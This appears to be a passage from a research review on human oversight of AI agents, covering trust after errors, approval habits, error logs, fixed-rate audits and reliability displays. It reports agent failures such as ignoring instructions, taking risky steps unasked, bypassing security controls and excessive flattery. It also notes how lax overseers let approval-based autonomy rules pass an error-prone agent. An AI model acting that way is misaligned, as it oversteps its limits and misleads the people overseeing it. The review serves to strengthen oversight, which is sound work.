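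Experiencing a failure seems to reassure people. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) showed 73 frequent users descriptions of agents' failures, such as ignoring an instruction or taking a risky step without asking. People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They were also 0.9 points more willing to delegate again and thought the failure easier to notice. They may have learned that the damage was manageable. But the sample included only people who still use agents often, so it missed anyone who had given up after a bad failure.

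As precautions, people who had experienced a failure more often suggested rewording their instructions or checking the agent's work by hand, while those who had only imagined one more often suggested restricting what the agent could do. One participant had made a habit of reviewing every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. These are self-reports, and the study did not check how long such habits last.

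Experience may also change when people step in. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code let it act without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share grows with experience. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They may be shifting from approving every step to watching for steps that look wrong, which would save effort but miss a harmful step that looks ordinary.

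### Does losing trust quickly protect overseers?

A sharp loss of trust after an error could be useful if it makes overseers careful before a more serious error occurs. The strongest evidence is that Jones and colleagues' students rarely gave up a correct answer they were sure of once they knew the chatbot had been wrong four times. The spacecraft students also followed fewer wrong diagnoses after an early failure. If Yu and colleagues are right about habituation, reviewers gradually check less while things go well, and an occasional alarming error could help counter this.

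The same reaction could also do harm if people abandon useful systems, or if their caution fades or focuses on the wrong things. The evidence that people abandon useful systems is mixed. Liu reanalysed data from 223 people with an average of 15.5 years' experience in dermatology, who each judged 24 cases, including five with wrong AI advice. When the AI was wrong and their own first answer was right, they kept their answer 85 percent of the time. But when the AI was right and their first answer was wrong, they switched to its answer only 10 percent of the time.

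Among 244 people who judged art in a similar experiment, those who best resisted wrong advice also tended to do worse when the advice was right. Being cautious about all advice therefore loses some of the benefit of correct advice. However, neither dataset shows that errors caused the caution. The dermatology participants may have been reluctant to take a machine's advice from the start.

Anthis and colleagues give better evidence on how errors affect use. They showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If only the tool's record mattered, a person indifferent to risk would bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, which may explain why they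 bid less. But the tool's success rate was 44 percent lower in the worst record than in the best, while the average bid was only 22 percent lower, so by this measure people reacted too little to the errors.

Whether the tool had failed on simple or complicated diagrams also made no reliable difference. This contrasts with the earlier experiments in which failures on easy tasks reduced trust in an aid more. The difference may be because Anthis and colleagues showed everyone every failure, so people were no longer more likely to notice errors on easy tasks.

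There is more support for the second harm, that overseers are not cautious where they need to be. Freel and colleagues found that severe errors lower trust more than minor ones, which should help overseers as long as they notice the severe ones. But the kinds of failure that Mittal and colleagues' participants considered most serious were generally the ones they thought hardest to notice. Bypassing a security control is one example, and only 5 of the 17 people asked about it had knowingly experienced it.

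Being careful with one kind of check also does not make people careful with others. Among the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even excellent code review would not catch a command that deletes data without leaving a trace in the code. Similarly, the students in Bahner and colleagues' experiment who practised with overlooked faults were careful about one kind of failure but no better at catching another.

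On this evidence, a sharp loss of trust helps when the overseer learns of errors promptly and the next error is of a similar kind. The users studied so far provide little evidence that people abandon useful AI systems after one mistake, though people who have already stopped using them are hard to study. Misplaced caution is the more pressing problem, because people adjust their trust after errors they can see, and the dangerous errors are often hidden.

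### Recording errors by kind of case

Overseers could judge where to be cautious better from a log of errors than from memory. Mittal and colleagues asked their participants to recall a failure before showing them any examples. Only about half described a specific one, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 kinds of failure in the study. How often they recalled a kind of failure was unrelated to how many people had experienced it. For instance, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery or apology had encountered it, but no participant had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure.

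A useful log would record the kind of task, the kind of error, how it was discovered and the version of the model. The kinds of task and error would show whether errors cluster, and the version would show which entries might no longer apply after an update. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) similarly recommends that people working with an AI system see where it has succeeded and failed in each subject area as the evidence accumulates. Only 20 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did.

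An organisation could also use the record to decide how much freedom to give an agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a rule that sets this freedom separately for each type of action. Once people have approved about 95 percent of the agent's requests for an action unchanged, the agent may perform it without asking, though irreversible actions always need approval. Treating each type separately is sensible because it keeps a good record in one kind of work from excusing a bad one in another. But the 95 percent figure comes from a single practitioner's article and is not based on any measurement.

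The rule also has the weakness shown in the invented example. Suppose an agent is wrong one time in ten, and the overseer approves every output in which they notice no error. If they notice 30 percent of the errors, they approve 97 percent of outputs and the agent passes the test. If they notice 60 percent, they approve 94 percent and the agent fails. A careless overseer would therefore give this agent more freedom. Approval rates are safe to use only if someone independently checks a sample of what the overseer approved.

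### Auditing a fixed share of outputs

Such a check should cover a fixed share of outputs, chosen at random, however much the overseer trusts the system. Otherwise auditing will lapse along with ordinary checking. If the auditors examine outputs thoroughly, they learn both the true error rate and the share of errors the overseer notices, the figure missing from the invented example. Planted errors can also measure that share, but not the system's own error rate.

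Small audits give only rough answers. If an organisation audits 50 outputs a week and finds 20 errors in the first 200, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 15 percent. If the overseer had noticed six of those 20 errors, their detection rate could be anywhere from 15 to 52 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10 to 15 percent, the organisation would need to audit about 680 outputs before the change and 680 after it. At 50 a week, each set would take almost 14 weeks, and the developer may have updated the model again by then.

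It makes sense to audit a fixed share of the work regardless of how anyone feels about the system, with a larger share where an error would do the most harm and for a set period after each update. Auditors must also be able to tell whether an output is right, which can be expensive in medicine and impossible for some kinds of advice.

Yu and colleagues suggest starting an audit when a reviewer has approved many changes in a row. They also propose rotating reviewers and showing each one how their approval rate has changed, alongside the defects later found. These measures fit the problem the researchers identified, but the researchers did not test them. No one seems to have tested whether overseers catch more errors with fixed-rate audits than with ordinary review either. The case for auditing rests on the arithmetic of sampling, which is sound, and on the assumption that organisations will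 act on what they find.

### Showing people how reliable the system is

In an experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people saw a summary of a tool's successes and failures before they bid. Their bids moved in the right direction but not far enough. Because everyone saw a summary, the experiment cannot show how much the summary helped.

Jones and colleagues compared students who were promptly told whether a chatbot had been right with students who were not. The feedback made students much better at resisting a chatbot that was usually wrong, but worse at catching the first error of one that had always been right. A display that reads "98 percent accurate" could likewise make an overseer worse at catching the other 2 percent. A record broken down by kind of case might avoid this by showing where those errors occur, but this has not been tested.

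Better self-knowledge may not be enough either. Liu reanalysed an experiment in which a tutorial helped people judge their own performance on logic problems more accurately. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had taken the tutorial did no better than those who had not. The estimated effect was −1.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0).

Prompt feedback on whether each piece of advice was right has the best experimental support of these remedies, but it is also the hardest to provide in the work where overseers most need it. A developer can often get it by running a test before accepting a change, but a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and the AI system may have changed several times by then.
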